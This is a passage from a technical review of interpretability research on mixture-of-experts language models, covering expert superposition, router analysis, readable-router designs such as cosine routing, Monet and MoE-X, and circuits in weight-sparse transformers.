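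But the number of experts grows very quickly. With 20 features and two active at a time, this scheme needs 190 experts, and with 100 features and five active, it needs about 75 million. The router in this scheme also receives each feature in its own input coordinate, while a language model's router receives the residual stream, where the features are mixed together.

Chaudhari and colleagues also trained small networks to compress 100 features and rebuild them. One was an ordinary (dense) network with 20 hidden dimensions, and the others divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. All the mixture-of-experts networks had less superposition than the dense network, and those with more experts stored fewer features per dimension. But the dense network rebuilt the features more accurately at every level of sparsity, although the gap shrank with more experts. Some of the reduction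 in superposition may therefore come from the mixture-of-experts networks storing less.

Even in these toy networks, 461 of 1,000 experts (ten in each of 100 networks) represented no feature cleanly, meaning without substantial overlap. Another 387 represented one feature cleanly, and 152 represented two or more. The router influenced which features an expert represented cleanly. When the researchers set the router's starting weights to send certain features to certain experts, each expert usually ended up cleanly representing the most important of its assigned features.

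### Probing neurons inside real experts

Herbst and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears in language models. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, including verbs, LaTeX subscripts, code comments and tokens that contain a digit. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples, and trained linear classifiers, called probes, to detect the concept from only k neurons, with k from 1 to 64. (This k is not the number of active experts.) If a probe needs only one neuron, the concept has something close to a neuron of its own.

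In the mixture-of-experts models, probes that used a single neuron often did nearly as well as probes that used 64. In dense models, single-neuron probes did much worse, and the gap closed only as the probes used more neurons. This gap appeared in all four categories of concept: parts of speech, LaTeX, code and general text. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1.3 billion parameters per token, even beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mainly from sparse routing rather than from the total number of parameters.

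The comparison holds the number of parameters roughly constant, but it favours the mixture-of-experts models in two ways. First, it reports the best result for each concept, and these models have many more components to choose from. OLMo-7B's score is the best of 32 probes, one for each MLP layer, while OLMoE's is the best of up to 1,024, because it has 16 layers of 64 experts. Second, OLMoE's neurons are smaller, so it has about three times as many as OLMo-7B, which gives more chances to find a dedicated neuron.

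Their finding that neurons become cleaner as routing becomes sparser has the same problem, because among the models they tested, those with sparser routing also tend to have more experts.

| Model | Experts per layer | Share active per token | Experts in the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 25% | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 12.5% | 768 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 12.5% | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 6.25% | 6,144 |

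Mixtral scored noticeably lower than Qwen3. Sparsity could explain the difference, but so could the fact that Qwen3 has 24 times as many experts to pick from.

The other advantage comes from the choice of tokens. The researchers probed each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, and they acknowledge that the router had already acted as a coarse filter. In a dense layer, a neuron that responds to both closing brackets and Korean text would be plainly polysemantic. If a router sends all Korean text to other experts, the same neuron with the same weights looks like a bracket detector. That description is accurate for predicting the model's behaviour, because the neuron never runs on Korean text. But it holds only as long as the router keeps sending Korean text elsewhere, so the explanation must also cover what the router does.

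### One sentence per expert

Herbst and colleagues then treated whole experts as the unit to interpret. For each expert, they found the passages in which it changed the residual stream most, measured by gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, and asked a language model for a one-sentence description. A second model used the description to tell ten of the expert's passages from ten that strongly activated other experts. They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3 and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most descriptions achieved an F1 score above 0.8. (F1 combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

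The descriptions mostly name narrow tasks. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes LaTeX brackets, and an earlier one completes chemical suffixes. To test the descriptions, the researchers had a language model write new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts and checked them by hand. For example, "We need to address the elephant in the room" should activate an expert at "the" and lead it to promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select the expert 80 per cent of the time.

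These tests still use the strongest examples, which also misled the evaluators of SoLU neurons. Such examples can leave out some of what an expert does. For example, an expert in layer 11 of OLMoE was labeled as completing common abbreviations because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.". It also completed "An" to "Answers", "j" to "jungle" and the drive letter in file paths, and its label scored only 0.46.

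Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method to OLMoE but scored it differently. They included ordinary tokens that the router sent to the expert, made 15 per cent of the examples positive instead of half, and told the scoring model to reject loose matches. The average F1 fell to 0.31, and 19 per cent of the experts scored exactly zero because their descriptions were too narrow. The two averages are not directly comparable, because always answering "yes" scores 0.67 on the balanced test and 0.26 on this one. But 0.31 is only slightly above that 0.26 baseline. On this evidence, the short descriptions capture what an expert does when it matters most to the output but miss much of what the router sends it.

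### What sends a token to an expert

Earlier studies found little evidence of routing by subject. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral's router distributed tokens among experts in nearly the same way for physics-style papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Some routing followed syntax, with indentation in code always going to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers. In the middle layers, neighbouring tokens shared their top expert about twice as often as expected by chance. OLMoE's experts seem to specialise more by subject, and its routing settles early. According to *OLMoE* (2024), about 80 per cent of the router's choices after 40 per cent of training already matched its final ones, compared with 12.5 per cent for random routing.

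Lasy and colleagues suggest that researchers had been looking for the wrong kind of specialisation. A layer has far more fine-grained topics and constructions to handle than it has experts, so each expert must take several. Under what they call the domain specialisation hypothesis, the topics and constructions an expert handles are related, like anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under the *superposed specialisation hypothesis*, an expert handles a collection of largely unrelated features.

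Their method, RouterInterp, uses sparse autoencoder features to find out which hypothesis is right. An expert is selected if its score sᵢ exceeds a threshold τᵢ, the k-th highest score among the other experts, so the margin is mᵢ = sᵢ − τᵢ. If a feature has activation z and decoder direction d, its estimated contribution to the margin is

c = z · (d · ∇mᵢ)

where ∇mᵢ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the residual stream. For each feature, the researchers average the positive contributions over tokens that go to the expert and subtract the average over tokens that do not. The features with the largest differences are the most characteristic of the expert.

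They then took the top 20 features of each expert, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one coherent subject, its features should all fall into one cluster. On average, they fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in OLMoE. Twenty features drawn at random from 50 equal-sized clusters would fall into about 16.6 clusters on average (50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰)).

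The result rules out experts with a single narrow subject. It is weaker evidence against experts on broad subjects, because an expert for all of medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters. The figure for chance is also uncertain, because real clusters differ in size. If five clusters held half of all features, a random draw would cover only about 13.4 clusters. Lasy and colleagues report the test for just one layer of each model, the deepest they studied.

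One expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers picked at random, handles a mixture of words for bruises and other injuries, code and mathematical notation, the last syllables of brand names, and names of electronic components such as diodes and resistors. The researchers also repeated Mixtral's test on 16 kinds of text. Most experts in gpt-oss-20b received each kind at or below its share of the whole collection, but a few strongly favoured code or scientific papers.

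The features predict routing fairly well. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, simple classifiers using 128 active features per token reached a macro-F1 (the average F1 across experts) of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for predictions from the token alone. Keeping only the strongest feature at each token reduced the score to 0.19, so a typical routing choice depends on many features. Across layers, the score ranged from 0.44 in layer 16 to 0.79 in layer 20.

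The router is linear, so a linear classifier given the router's full input could reproduce its scores exactly. An F1 of 0.73 therefore shows how much the autoencoder loses. At layer 16, where it left 19 per cent of the variance unexplained, classifiers using the 128 most active raw coordinates of the stream did better than those using the autoencoder's features, at 0.56. The autoencoders also read the stream before the layer's attention step, while the router reads it afterwards, so whatever attention adds can change the choice of expert without appearing in the explanation.

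Turning the features into words loses more. RouterInterp gives a language model texts in which a feature is active, separated by whether the expert was selected, and has it describe the expert based on 45 features. These descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of the expert's most frequent tokens. The descriptions are clearly better than the lists, but a person relying on them would still make many wrong predictions about when an expert runs. They also get longer with every feature added, and past a certain point they are just lists of features.

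### Why routers might mix features

One reason Lasy and colleagues give to expect mixed experts is interference. As with superposition in general, an expert can reuse its neurons for unrelated features that are rarely active together, while features that often occur together interfere less if they are in different experts.

If interference were the dominant influence, however, an expert's features should be more varied than a random selection and fall into more than 16.6 clusters. They fall into about 11, and even with the lower estimate of chance, they are somewhat more alike than random features. This objection isn't decisive, because similarity of meaning is a rough proxy for being active together. "Bruise" and "abrasion" are close in meaning but rarely fall on the same token, so one expert can handle both without interference. A direct test would compare how often features assigned to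 the same expert are active on the same token with how often features assigned to different experts are.

A linear router also tends to keep related features together. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) proves that such a router must give similar scores to tokens whose vectors are similar in the directions it uses, and confirms the pattern in five models. The residual stream's geometry therefore groups some tokens even without interference. Tokens with different vectors may still get the same experts.

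The other reason is load balancing. Suppose a layer has four experts and a batch contains only computer code. The balancing loss is lowest if each expert gets a quarter of the code. The same is true if the next batch contains only poetry, so over many such batches, training pushes every expert towards handling some of everything. According to Wang and colleagues, if all the vectors in a batch share a component μ, a router that balances the load must give every expert nearly the same score for μ. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the routing. In a batch of code, μ would include whatever marks the text as code, so the router learns to ignore that information.

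Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, tested the effect of batch size directly. Most open-source training software computes the balancing loss separately on each small slice of a batch, and a slice may hold only a few texts. They trained otherwise identical models with the loss computed over slices or over the whole batch. Experts trained with slices received nearly equal shares of code, mathematics and literature, while those trained with whole batches developed clear preferences for particular domains. Whole batches also improved predictions. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 7.38 to 7.20.

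A larger batch has more tokens as well as more variety, so as a control, Qiu and colleagues computed the loss on samples the size of a slice, drawn at random from the whole batch. Perplexity was 7.21, almost as good as with the full batch, which shows that the improvement came from the variety.

This is good evidence that balancing over small slices prevents experts from specialising by subject, but it is less clear that such balancing explains the mixtures in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues support their argument by noting that OLMoE's batches of 4 million tokens are a tiny fraction of its training data. But Qiu and colleagues obtained specialised experts with batches of 2 to 4 million tokens. The explanation depends on whether the developers balanced the load over the whole batch or over slices of it. OpenAI has not reported the batch size for gpt-oss-20b.

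Balancing is probably not the only cause of diffuse routing. In small models described in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), routing was diffuse even without a balancing loss. Tasks matched experts clearly only when the researchers added a loss that rewarded this. The routing function may also matter. *ReMoE* (2024) replaces the top-k step with ReLU, and its experts specialised by domain, while those of a comparable standard model mostly did not.

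Some of the mixing may serve no purpose. For each token in passages of correct mathematical reasoning, Yoon and colleagues compared the router's choice of experts with 32 other sets of the same size. On the hardest 7 per cent of tokens, Qwen3's router had picked the best of the 33 sets only 0.8 per cent of the time, less often than a random pick would. Using the best set raised the average probability of the correct token from 40 to 61 per cent. A better router would gain less than that, because the researchers used the correct token to identify the best set. They saw a similar pattern in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, the two models in the RouterInterp study. An explanation of why the router chose certain experts for a hard token may have to include chance events early in training.

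### A clear neuron in a mixed expert

An expert can have monosemantic neurons even if the router selects it for several unrelated reasons. Suppose an expert has two neurons, one that represents only injuries and one that represents only electronic components. The router selects the expert if either feature is present, so the routing decision has two meanings, and the shortest accurate description of the expert is "injuries or components". Lasy and colleagues make the same distinction between what an expert's weights represent and what causes the router to select it.

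The neuron-level results of Herbst and colleagues are therefore compatible with mixed routing. Their broader claim, that experts are coherent units with one describable task, is harder to reconcile with it. Their descriptions scored low on ordinary routed tokens, which suggests that they missed much of the mixture by selecting passages according to how strongly the expert affected the output. An expert might have a strong effect when it does one task and weak effects when it does many others. Whether the weak effects matter for the model's predictions is unknown, but one could test this by switching the expert off only on the tokens that its description fails to cover.

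Clear neurons still help explain a particular output, since the router activates only a few experts and their neurons may have simple meanings. But an explanation that takes the routing as given leaves out why the router selected those experts, just as one that freezes attention patterns leaves out how the patterns were computed.

### Displaced from the MLP, inherited or new

A dense layer has no router whose opacity we can compare with that of a mixture-of-experts router. Routing could be hard to explain for three separate reasons, and each requires a different comparison.

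The router's input is hard to interpret, and this difficulty is probably an unexplained remainder. Wang and colleagues argue that understanding expert specialisation is at least as hard as understanding the geometry of the residual stream, which is an open problem in dense models too. To test whether the mixture-of-experts architecture adds to the difficulty, researchers could compare it with a dense model that has similar loss and the same training data. They could train sparse autoencoders of the same size on both residual streams and compare reconstruction errors and the quality of the feature descriptions. If the two streams were equally hard to interpret, the routing problem would largely be one that dense models already have, whereas a harder mixture-of-experts stream would mean that the architecture had made the stream less interpretable by moving some opacity into it.

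Grouping features into experts is new, at least as an explicit decision. In a dense layer, each neuron has its own threshold, and no component switches a thousand neurons on or off together. But dense neurons might form similar groups without a router. To check, researchers could divide a dense layer into expert-sized blocks of neurons that tend to be active on the same tokens, then apply the cluster test to the features that activate each block. If the blocks also covered about 11 clusters, mixture-of-experts models would only have made visible a mixture that already exists in dense layers.

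Displacement would mean that the router now separates features that the neurons of a dense MLP would otherwise have to tell apart. The bracket neuron shows how this could happen, and the toy networks suggest that selection can replace compression, but nobody has demonstrated displacement in a language model. One could probe dense neurons on the same restricted sets of tokens that experts receive, choosing from equally many groups of neurons. If the dense neurons then looked just as monosemantic, the router's filtering of tokens would account for the difference. One could also send every token through one expert, including those the router normally sends elsewhere, and check whether its neurons remain monosemantic. A fall in their scores would show that their clarity depends on the router, although some of the fall could occur because the expert never trained on such tokens.

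Until someone runs these comparisons, the safest reading is that routing is hard to interpret mainly because the residual stream is, and that the way experts group features adds to the difficulty. This suggests that developers could make routing easier to interpret by giving the router a more legible rule, such as the cosine similarity in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), or by making experts so small and numerous that each needs to handle only a few features.

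## Mixture-of-experts models with readable routers

Some researchers try to make routing readable by sending each token to the nearest experts in a small geometric space. Others use a very large number of tiny experts, or have the router favour experts that would use few neurons. These designs make it easier to see how the router reached a decision. But researchers classified individual experts in only one of these models, and most of those experts still had no single clear meaning. None of the designs simplifies the vector the router uses to choose experts.

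### Routing to the nearest centroid

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, study a small language model in which every expert has a position in a 64-dimensional space. A matrix P projects the token's vector h into this space, and the router rescales the result to length one:

p = Ph / ‖Ph‖

Each expert i has a learned position of its own, the centroid cᵢ, which also has length one. The expert's score is the cosine of the angle between the two, multiplied by 30:

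sᵢ = 30 · (p · cᵢ)

The router then keeps the highest scores and turns them into weights with a softmax, as in an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer.

For example, suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, P keeps the first two, and the router selects two of three experts. A token with h = (4, 3, 5) projects to (4, 3), which has length 5, so p = (0.8, 0.6).

| Expert | Centroid | Cosine | Score | Weight |
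|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 24.0 | 0.008 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 28.8 | 0.992 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 18.0 | 0 |

The token lies 16 degrees from B's centroid and 37 degrees from A's, and with the factor of 30, this difference gives B nearly all of the weight. This fully describes the decision, but only in terms of angles. To explain it in words, we would need to know what kinds of tokens lie in that part of the space.

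This router selects the same experts as an ordinary linear router whose rows are cᵢᵀP, because dividing by ‖Ph‖ scales all of a token's scores by the same factor. That changes the experts' weights but not their ranking. In the example, the undivided scores are proportional to 4, 4.8 and 3. The main restriction is that the router can use at most 64 dimensions of the stream.

### Experts with a single neuron

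The experts in this model are as small as an expert can be. Each has one hidden neuron:

E(h) = u · SiLU(v · h)

Here v is the direction the expert reads, u is the direction it writes, and SiLU is another smooth variant of ReLU. Such experts are called rank-1. If expert B in the example has v = (0, 0, 1), it computes SiLU(5) ≈ 4.97 and, after weighting, adds 4.93u to the stream. B reads the one coordinate that the router did not use, so we can't predict how strongly B will respond from knowing why the router chose it.

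A rank-1 expert can only push the stream along one line, whatever its input. Multiplying u by the unembedding matrix gives the words that this push directly favours, ignoring what later layers do with it. A single writing direction can still favour both cities and diseases, so Ternovtsii and Bilak go too far when they conclude from this that the experts are monosemantic by construction. A layer of 1,024 rank-1 experts is in effect an MLP layer with 1,024 neurons, of which the router lets at most 12 run on each token. Neurons in an ordinary MLP layer also have one reading and one writing direction each, and they are often polysemantic.

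The researchers inspected the ten words most strongly associated with each of the model's 8,192 experts. For about 15 per cent of experts, all ten words belonged to one category, such as European capitals or words like "before" and "earlier". Another 8 per cent turned one kind of thing into another, such as verb stems into suffixes. About 12 per cent collected very frequent tokens and tokeniser artefacts. The other 65 per cent were moderately polysemantic.

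For the clear experts, interventions provide better evidence than word lists. Ternovtsii and Bilak steered the model by adding an expert's centroid to the token's position, which makes the router more likely to choose that expert. Steering towards an expert for words about time raised the probability of such words on 43 of 44 prompts, by a median of 321 per cent. The increase was much smaller for other categories, down to 3 per cent for social words such as "family" and "team". When they changed the writing direction of a geographic expert, the probability of geographic words fell by 46 per cent on relevant prompts and did not change on control prompts.

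They also blocked single experts. Blocking an expert for time lowered the probability of time words by about a third. Blocking experts for numbers or connectives did almost nothing, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert also had no effect, but this is a weak control because at most 12 of 1,024 experts run on a token, so a random one would usually have been idle. A fairer control would block a different expert that the router had selected.

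All of these tests concern what an expert does once it runs. They provide little evidence about whether its centroid explains why tokens normally reach it, since steering moves the token there artificially. The results also don't depend on cosine routing. Ternovtsii and Bilak steered a model with a linear router by adding a constant to one expert's score, and the effects were comparable. They see transparency as the advantage of cosine routing, because they could find experts from the centroids, whereas with the linear router they had to run prompts and see which experts responded. In principle, though, the rows of a linear router are also directions that one can compare with token vectors.

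### Easier to inspect, but hardly more specialised

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, compared cosine and linear routers. Its experts were larger, with 256 neurons each, and its "semantic anchors" served as centroids in the full space of token vectors. The researchers trained each kind of router three times with the same recipe. Under one training schedule, perplexity was 12.57 for cosine routing and 12.45 for linear routing. Under another, it was 12.52 for cosine routing and 12.57 for linear routing.

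Experts also specialised to a nearly equal degree under each router. Three language models rated the coherence of the most characteristic tokens of 2,041 experts from 1 to 10, without knowing which router each expert came from. The average difference between routers was less than 0.2 points. All three models classified roughly half of the experts as specialising in syntax, such as punctuation and suffixes, rather than in topics. The study attributes the quality of specialisation to the training recipe and presents easier inspection as the main advantage of cosine routing. Some smaller differences also favoured cosine routing. Its experts received a somewhat narrower range of tokens, the sharpness of its choices varied less from layer to layer, and in the deeper layers it sent the pieces of a word to the same expert slightly more often.

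In one of the study's examples, the first-layer router sent "film" mainly to an expert that receives "film" and "movie", and "December" mainly to one that receives other months. But it sent "1995" to two experts, one whose typical tokens included "Tri", "cost" and "red", and another whose typical tokens included "national". The similarity scores behind that choice are as visible as the others, but they don't explain it in a way a person could use. The descriptions of the experts came from lists of the tokens each one received, and researchers can compile such lists just as well for a linear router. The study also acknowledges that the computation inside each expert remains opaque.

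### Monet and its 262,144 experts

If an expert mixes features because it has too many to handle, adding experts should help. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found some support for this in image classifiers, where removing one expert affected fewer classes of image when the model had more experts. In language models, the most ambitious attempt is by Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*. Each layer of a Monet model has 262,144 experts, which would take up far too much memory if each had its own weights. Park and colleagues instead store 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and every combination counts as an expert:

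Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx)

One router scores the first halves, another scores the second halves, and an expert's weight is the product of its two halves' scores. Training adds two losses to the usual next-word objective: one spreads tokens evenly over the halves, and the other favors routers that each put most of their weight on one half. A second version of Monet splits the experts differently. The better of the two, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 0.511 on eight benchmarks, against 0.520 for an ordinary model with 3.8 billion.

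To find out what an expert does, Park and colleagues listed the tokens that give it the highest routing weights. One expert responds to chemical formulas and another to US states, and two separate experts handle "Bay" in "Bay Area" and in "Bayesian". They also removed groups of experts. Deleting the experts that favoured Python from a model trained on computer code lowered the model's score on Python problems by 30.6 percentage points, but lowered its scores on five other languages by only 1.1 points on average.

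This is strong evidence that knowledge of Python is located in a separable group of experts. It is weaker evidence about individual experts, because the groups are large. In a similar experiment on academic subjects, about 2.2 per cent of experts, or nearly 5,800 per layer, qualified as specialists in a given subject.

Monet's experts are also not fully independent. Suppose expert (3, 7) handles dogs and expert (5, 2) handles taxes. If both are relevant to a token and each half gets a weight of 0.5, experts (3, 2) and (5, 7) also run, with the same weight of 0.25 as the intended two, whatever their functions. Monet layers have several pairs of routers, which can reduce the problem, but it is unavoidable within each pair.

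### MoE-X and routing by sparsity

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, suspect that this interdependence harms interpretability. They trained small models on chess games and measured how well single neurons, scaled by the router's weights, identify facts about the board. For coverage of board properties, Monet's two versions scored 0.312 and 0.283, an ordinary model scored 0.356, and a standard mixture-of-experts model scored 0.424. The comparison is not entirely fair to Monet, because it tests single neurons and Park and colleagues make their claims about whole experts.

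Yang and colleagues' own design, MoE-X, has only eight experts per layer, two of them active. The experts use ReLU, so most of their neurons are exactly zero on any given token, and the router chooses the experts in which the fewest neurons would be active. Computing every expert to find out would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number. Treating the weights of an expert's D neurons as if they came from a normal distribution, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the neurons' inputs for the current token. The expected number of active neurons is then

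D · Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 2,048 neurons, an expert with μ/σ = −1 would have about 325 active and one with μ/σ = 0 would have 1,024, so the router prefers the first.

The routing scores estimate the actual sparsity well, with a correlation above 0.95 in absolute value. We can therefore describe the router's aim in one sentence, which we can't do for any other router in this section. But that description doesn't explain why a particular token activates few neurons in one expert and many in another. In the formula, μ is the product of the token's vector and the average of the expert's reading directions. The router tends to pick experts whose average direction points away from the token, and an average over 2,048 neurons is unlikely to correspond to a nameable feature. MoE-X has replaced an opaque router matrix with averages of the experts' own weights,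 which are probably no easier to read.

The router also contributes little to the measured improvement. On a second chess measure, which tests how well a model's neurons can reconstruct the whole board, MoE-X scored 0.840 and the standard mixture-of-experts model scored 0.734. ReLU alone accounted for most of this gain, scoring 0.829. On coverage, MoE-X barely beat the standard model (0.428 against 0.424). In language models, Yang and colleagues had another model describe 1,000 neurons from one layer and test the descriptions. The smaller MoE-X model roughly matched sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2, and the larger one did better. They tested how well the router finds sparse experts but did not examine attention. Park and colleagues analyse which tokens get high routing weights but likewise do not examine what in the residual stream produces those weights.

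### The other 85 per cent

Ternovtsii and Bilak give the most candid figure available for readable experts, 15 per cent, but no equivalent for the neurons of an ordinary model. The figure rises to 23 per cent if experts that turn one category into another are included. Automatic clustering left 73.5 per cent of experts outside any cluster. Most of what these experts do is unknown, and word lists may be the wrong way to find out, because the meaning could lie in combinations.

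A comment on a LessWrong post, *Interpretable by Construction*, explains how two experts could have a joint function that examining each one separately would miss. They might signal "dog" when only the first is active, "cat" when only the second is, and "bird" when both are. Simple addition could produce this pattern if the first expert added 10 points to the score of "dog" and 8 to that of "bird", and the second added 10 to "cat" and 8 to "bird". Together they would give "bird" 16 points and the other two 10 each. "Dog" would head the first expert's word list and "cat" the second's, so neither list would show that the pair predicts "bird".

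The post's author, who is building a similar model with up to 12 active experts per layer, agrees that there is room for such codes and proposes checking whether pairs of experts are active together more or less often than their separate frequencies predict. That test would produce many false positives, since experts for months and for years will often be active together because dates contain both. It would also be necessary to check whether the pair predicts something that neither expert predicts alone.

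In Ternovtsii and Bilak's model, the router can choose about 10²⁷ different sets of 12 experts from 1,024, and no single expert dominates in the later layers. By the last layer, the router's probabilities are as spread out as an even choice among about 137 experts. The later layers also contain the clearest experts. Experts in the same layer can interfere with each other under steering. Steering towards a time expert raised time words by 567 per cent, but only by 41 per cent when combined with steering towards a geographic expert in the same layer. Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute this to the steering method, which shifts the scores of all the layer's experts at once. Steering in two different layers gave nearly the sum of the separate effects.

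It is also possible that many of the experts do very little. The companion paper by Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, gives the perplexity of several versions of the model:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 12 neurons per MLP layer | 34.49 |
| Rank-1 experts, frozen random centroids | 35.03 |
| Rank-1 experts, cosine router | 33.93 |
| Rank-1 experts, linear router | 32.76 |
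| Ordinary, 1,120 neurons per MLP layer | 29.36 |

The last model has as many parameters as the cosine model but does about 93 times as much computation in its MLP layers. Going from 12 to 1,120 ordinary neurons per layer lowered perplexity by 5.1 points, while going from 12 neurons to 1,024 experts with a cosine router lowered it by 0.6. Most of the cosine model's ability to predict text must therefore come from its embeddings and attention layers, which neither paper analyses. The ordinary model with 12 neurons per layer relies on those parts just as heavily, so this does not amount to displacement. Much of the computation done by the model of equal parameter count appears to be missing from the cosine model.

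Learned routing also matters surprisingly little here, since freezing the centroids at random positions worsened performance by only 1.1 points. It may matter more in large models, where a readable rule might then be harder to achieve or reduce performance more.

### The vector that the router reads

The best evidence on what determines a routing decision comes from ordinary routers in larger models. A linear router with 32 experts can respond to at most 32 directions in the residual stream, and anything at right angles to them does not affect its choice. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) uses this to split the stream exactly into a part that can affect routing and a part that cannot, like the third coordinate in the earlier example. It does this for six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters.

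The readable part predicted a token's top expert in the same layer about 99 per cent of the time, as expected, but its top expert in the next layer only about 35 per cent of the time. The unreadable part predicted the next layer's choice in 65 to 75 per cent of cases. Ye and colleagues infer that experts transform information the router does not read into the signal for the next router, but the probes do not establish this. The next router reads different directions, so it may pick up information that was already in the stream, and attention also writes to the stream before the next router reads it. In either case, a router's weights and a list of centroids show only the last step of the decision.

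Ye and colleagues also argue that the natural unit to interpret is a token's path through several layers. In nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, tokens with the same sequence of top experts often shared a function. One path contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. This fits the finding by Lasy and colleagues that single experts mix unrelated features, since nine choices together can narrow down a token's function even when each choice is ambiguous. But nine layers of 32 experts allow 35 trillion paths, so a typical path is bound to be specific. Describing what a path's tokens have in common also does not explain any of the nine routing decisions.

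The narrowness of the readable part is a particular problem for cosine routing, because every feature that helps decide among 1,024 experts has to pass through the same 64 dimensions. There are probably more than 64 such features, in which case the routing space itself contains superposition. A small space is easier to plot and search than a large one, but it forces more compression. Training a sparse autoencoder on the projected positions would take little compute and would be a way to find out how many features the centroids separate.

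## Weight-sparse transformers: small circuits and what pruning leaves out

The designs so far each constrain one kind of component, such as the neurons or the experts, and leave the rest of the transformer mostly unchanged. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI constrain nearly all of it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they train small language models in which almost every weight is zero, including in the attention layers and the embeddings, which leaves few places for opaque computation. For some simple tasks, the parts of the model that seem to perform the task fit into one diagram. But the pruning method that finds these parts can also find tidy circuits that the complete model does not use, so the diagrams may explain less than they appear to.

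### One weight in a thousand

The models are similar in design to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and predict Python code. Most have eight layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They begin with dense matrices and, over the first half of training, lower the share of weights they keep. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

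Spreading a feature over many dimensions uses up more of a weight-sparse model's limited nonzero weights. Five neurons need 50 nonzero weights to read a feature that occupies ten dimensions of the residual stream, but only five if it occupies one. Sparsity also gives the stream favoured coordinates, because rotating it would fill the model's matrices with nonzero entries, whereas rotation is harmless in an ordinary transformer. We therefore have some reason to expect a single entry of the stream, which Gao and colleagues call a channel, to be meaningful on its own.

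Zero weights also guarantee that most features do not interact at all, an advantage that Leo Gao, who led the project, describes in a forum post called *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Dense models have many small connections between unrelated features, known as interference weights, which make it hard to read a circuit from the weights.

One component, a table with a score for every pair of tokens, is dense by design. The model uses the table's roughly 4.2 million numbers to predict the next token from the current one alone. Without it, the MLP and attention layers would have to use some of their few weights to memorise common pairs. This displaced computation is harmless because anyone can look up what an entry means.

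### Deleting what a task does not need

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on how the string began. In another, it follows a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string.

They then look for the smallest part of the model that can do the task. Their units, called nodes, are very small: a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single channel that a layer reads from or writes to. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node gets a mask m, which is 1 if the node stays in the circuit and 0 if it does not, and the node's activation x becomes

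x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · x̄

where x̄ is the node's average activation over the training text. A deleted node thus keeps a constant value but no longer responds to the input. This is called mean-ablation. The masks themselves are learned by gradient descent, with a smooth curve standing in for the jump from 0 to 1, on an objective that adds the number of remaining nodes to the loss on the task. The target is a loss of 0.15, roughly what a model gets if it gives the right token a probability of 86 per cent.

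### Closing a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer reads the embedding of the opening quotation mark and writes to two channels, one that detects a quotation mark of either kind and one that gives its type, positive for double and negative for single.

A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the final token is constant, so the position with the largest key gets the most attention. Suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the quotation mark and 0 at the 19 other tokens. The quotation mark receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 19), or about 89 per cent, of the attention. The head copies the type from there to the final token, where a positive value makes a double quotation mark more likely and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

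This explanation covers the QK circuit as well as the OV circuit, so we know why the head attends to the quotation mark. An explanation with frozen attention patterns would leave that out. Gao and colleagues also checked that the query is close to constant. Fixing its value on all kinds of code raised the model's loss by about a sixth as much as removing the query altogether.

The two MLP neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges in the whole model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 serve some other purpose, or none. Some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning on general code. For example, one node that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose it as a good example, and say that other nodes are not monosemantic on general text. In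 circuits for harder tasks, a concept is often spread across several nodes that also have other functions.

### Counting brackets with an average

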